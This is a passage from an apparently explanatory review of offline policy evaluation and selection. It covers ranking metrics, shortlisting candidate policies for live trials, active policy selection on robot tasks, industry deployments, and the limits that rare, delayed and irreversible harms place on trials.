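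In the paper's toy example, estimator X underestimates some good policies, while estimator Y overestimates some bad ones. The two have the same mean squared error (11.3), the same rank correlation with the truth (0.413) and no regret, since both rank the best policy first. But Y's top three include much worse policies, so its SharpeRatio@k is lower. For example, if the behaviour policy is worth 5, X's shortlist is worth 10, 9 and 8, and Y's is worth 10, 3 and 2, the ratio is 6.1 for X and 1.4 for Y.

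The measure has a serious flaw for anyone hoping to find an exceptional policy. Replacing the 10 on X's shortlist with a 20 lowers the ratio from 6.1 to 2.8, because an unusually good policy raises the standard deviation, which the measure counts as risk. A measure that counted only the policies worse than current practice would avoid this.

Kiyohara and colleagues also compare an estimator that consistently underestimates with one that ranks policies at random. The underestimating one scored higher when the behaviour policy was poor, but random ranking did better when the behaviour policy was already good, because it was more likely to shortlist an even better policy.

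A shortlist for a trial should include policies that might be excellent, as well as ones that are probably good. Suppose a trial can test two of three policies. A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.49, both almost certainly. C has a 10% chance of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0.2. If the test is accurate and the better policy is adopted, testing A and B yields 0.50 on average, while testing A and C yields 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. C therefore belongs on the shortlist, even though it has the lowest average and the lowest lower bound.

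This is why Yang and colleagues estimate the full range of plausible values for each policy. They draw one value per policy from these ranges, score each possible ranking as if the draws were true, repeat this many times, and choose the ranking with the best average score. The user chooses the score, such as the regret after testing the top $k$. In tests on a two-option problem and a simulated robot arm, ranking by a lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the average or an upper bound. Both problems are small, and the method treats the policies' values as independent, which is doubtful when all the estimates come from one log.

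### Letting each test guide the next

Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, choose the policies to test one at a time. They use the shrinkage formula to combine the estimate from the log with the average of the live runs, with the log's estimate in place of the prior mean. If the log's estimate is 0.6 with an error of 0.2, and 16 live runs, each with an error of 0.4, average 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.44.

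The method also estimates the values of policies it hasn't run. It compares the actions that two policies would take in the logged states and assumes that similar policies have similar values. It then makes an optimistic choice of which policy to run, taking the one with the highest upper bound, updates all the estimates and repeats. When the budget runs out, it recommends the policy with the highest estimated average instead.

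In simulated robot tasks with 200 candidate policies, combining the log's estimates with trial runs cut the regret of the log-based choice by more than half in fewer than 100 runs. Testing policies evenly and ignoring the log did worse than using the log alone, because single runs were noisy. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected the method, since many of them behaved alike. But a poor estimate from the log can lead to a worse choice, and with only 50 runs, ignoring the log was sometimes better.

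The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm that stacks objects, choosing among 20 policies at a time from a set of 36. Ranking them from the log alone already worked well, but with fewer than 200 evaluations the method found better ones. They then used it to pick five of 69 versions of the best policy saved at different stages of training. All five did 1.6% to 5.0% better on the robot than the version already in use.

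Companies have begun to describe similar routines. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) estimates each candidate's Q-values from data held back from training, then sends the top $k$ to live evaluation. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* uses past A/B tests to decide whether a policy that adapts to each user is worth deploying, though it tested this approach in a simulation.

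The clearest deployment is the job-search system in *SAGE* (2026). Candidates that pass an offline selection go to an A/B test, and the winner becomes the standard version. In one campaign of job alerts, the first round raised a standard measure of ranking quality by 8.4% and the number of daily users by 0.12%. The offline stage simulates search results and scores them with a model, so it is not strictly off-policy evaluation. The same model scores relevance in the live test, so its mistakes could inflate the scores in both stages. The number of daily users doesn't depend on that model, so it is better evidence, although the increase is small.

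### Rare failures, slow outcomes and permanent harm

A trial of 100 patients can distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 45%, but it is too small to reliably find a rare danger. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the trial dies from it. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such death. A clinic that gave the treatment to 10,000 patients after the small trial would expect ten deaths. Expanding in stages helps because doctors can stop when the first deaths appear, provided they recognise the cause.

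Slow outcomes also reduce the value of a trial. If the clinic treats 2,000 patients a year and success takes five years to measure, it will have treated all 10,000 patients before the result arrives. The clinic could use an earlier sign of success, but such signs can mislead, as blood pressure did in sepsis.

The calculation also assumed that stopping the trial stops the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that even a small trial releases a resistant infection that spreads beyond the clinic and does as much harm as losing 30,000 successes. The expected loss is then 300 successes, more than the expected gain of 190. We would learn little about this risk from a safe first trial, because 99% of such trials would end safely anyway. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* likewise points out that when we learn from experience, we see whether a catastrophe occurred but never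 how likely it was.

Konyushkova and colleagues rely on the robot's hardware to stop unsafe movements during a trial, and the policy then gets a low score. A hospital has no such safeguard against most dangers. Asking a mentor avoids the trial, but the mentor has to know about the danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never cause a complicated failure themselves, yet not recognise the steps that lead to it when someone else takes them.
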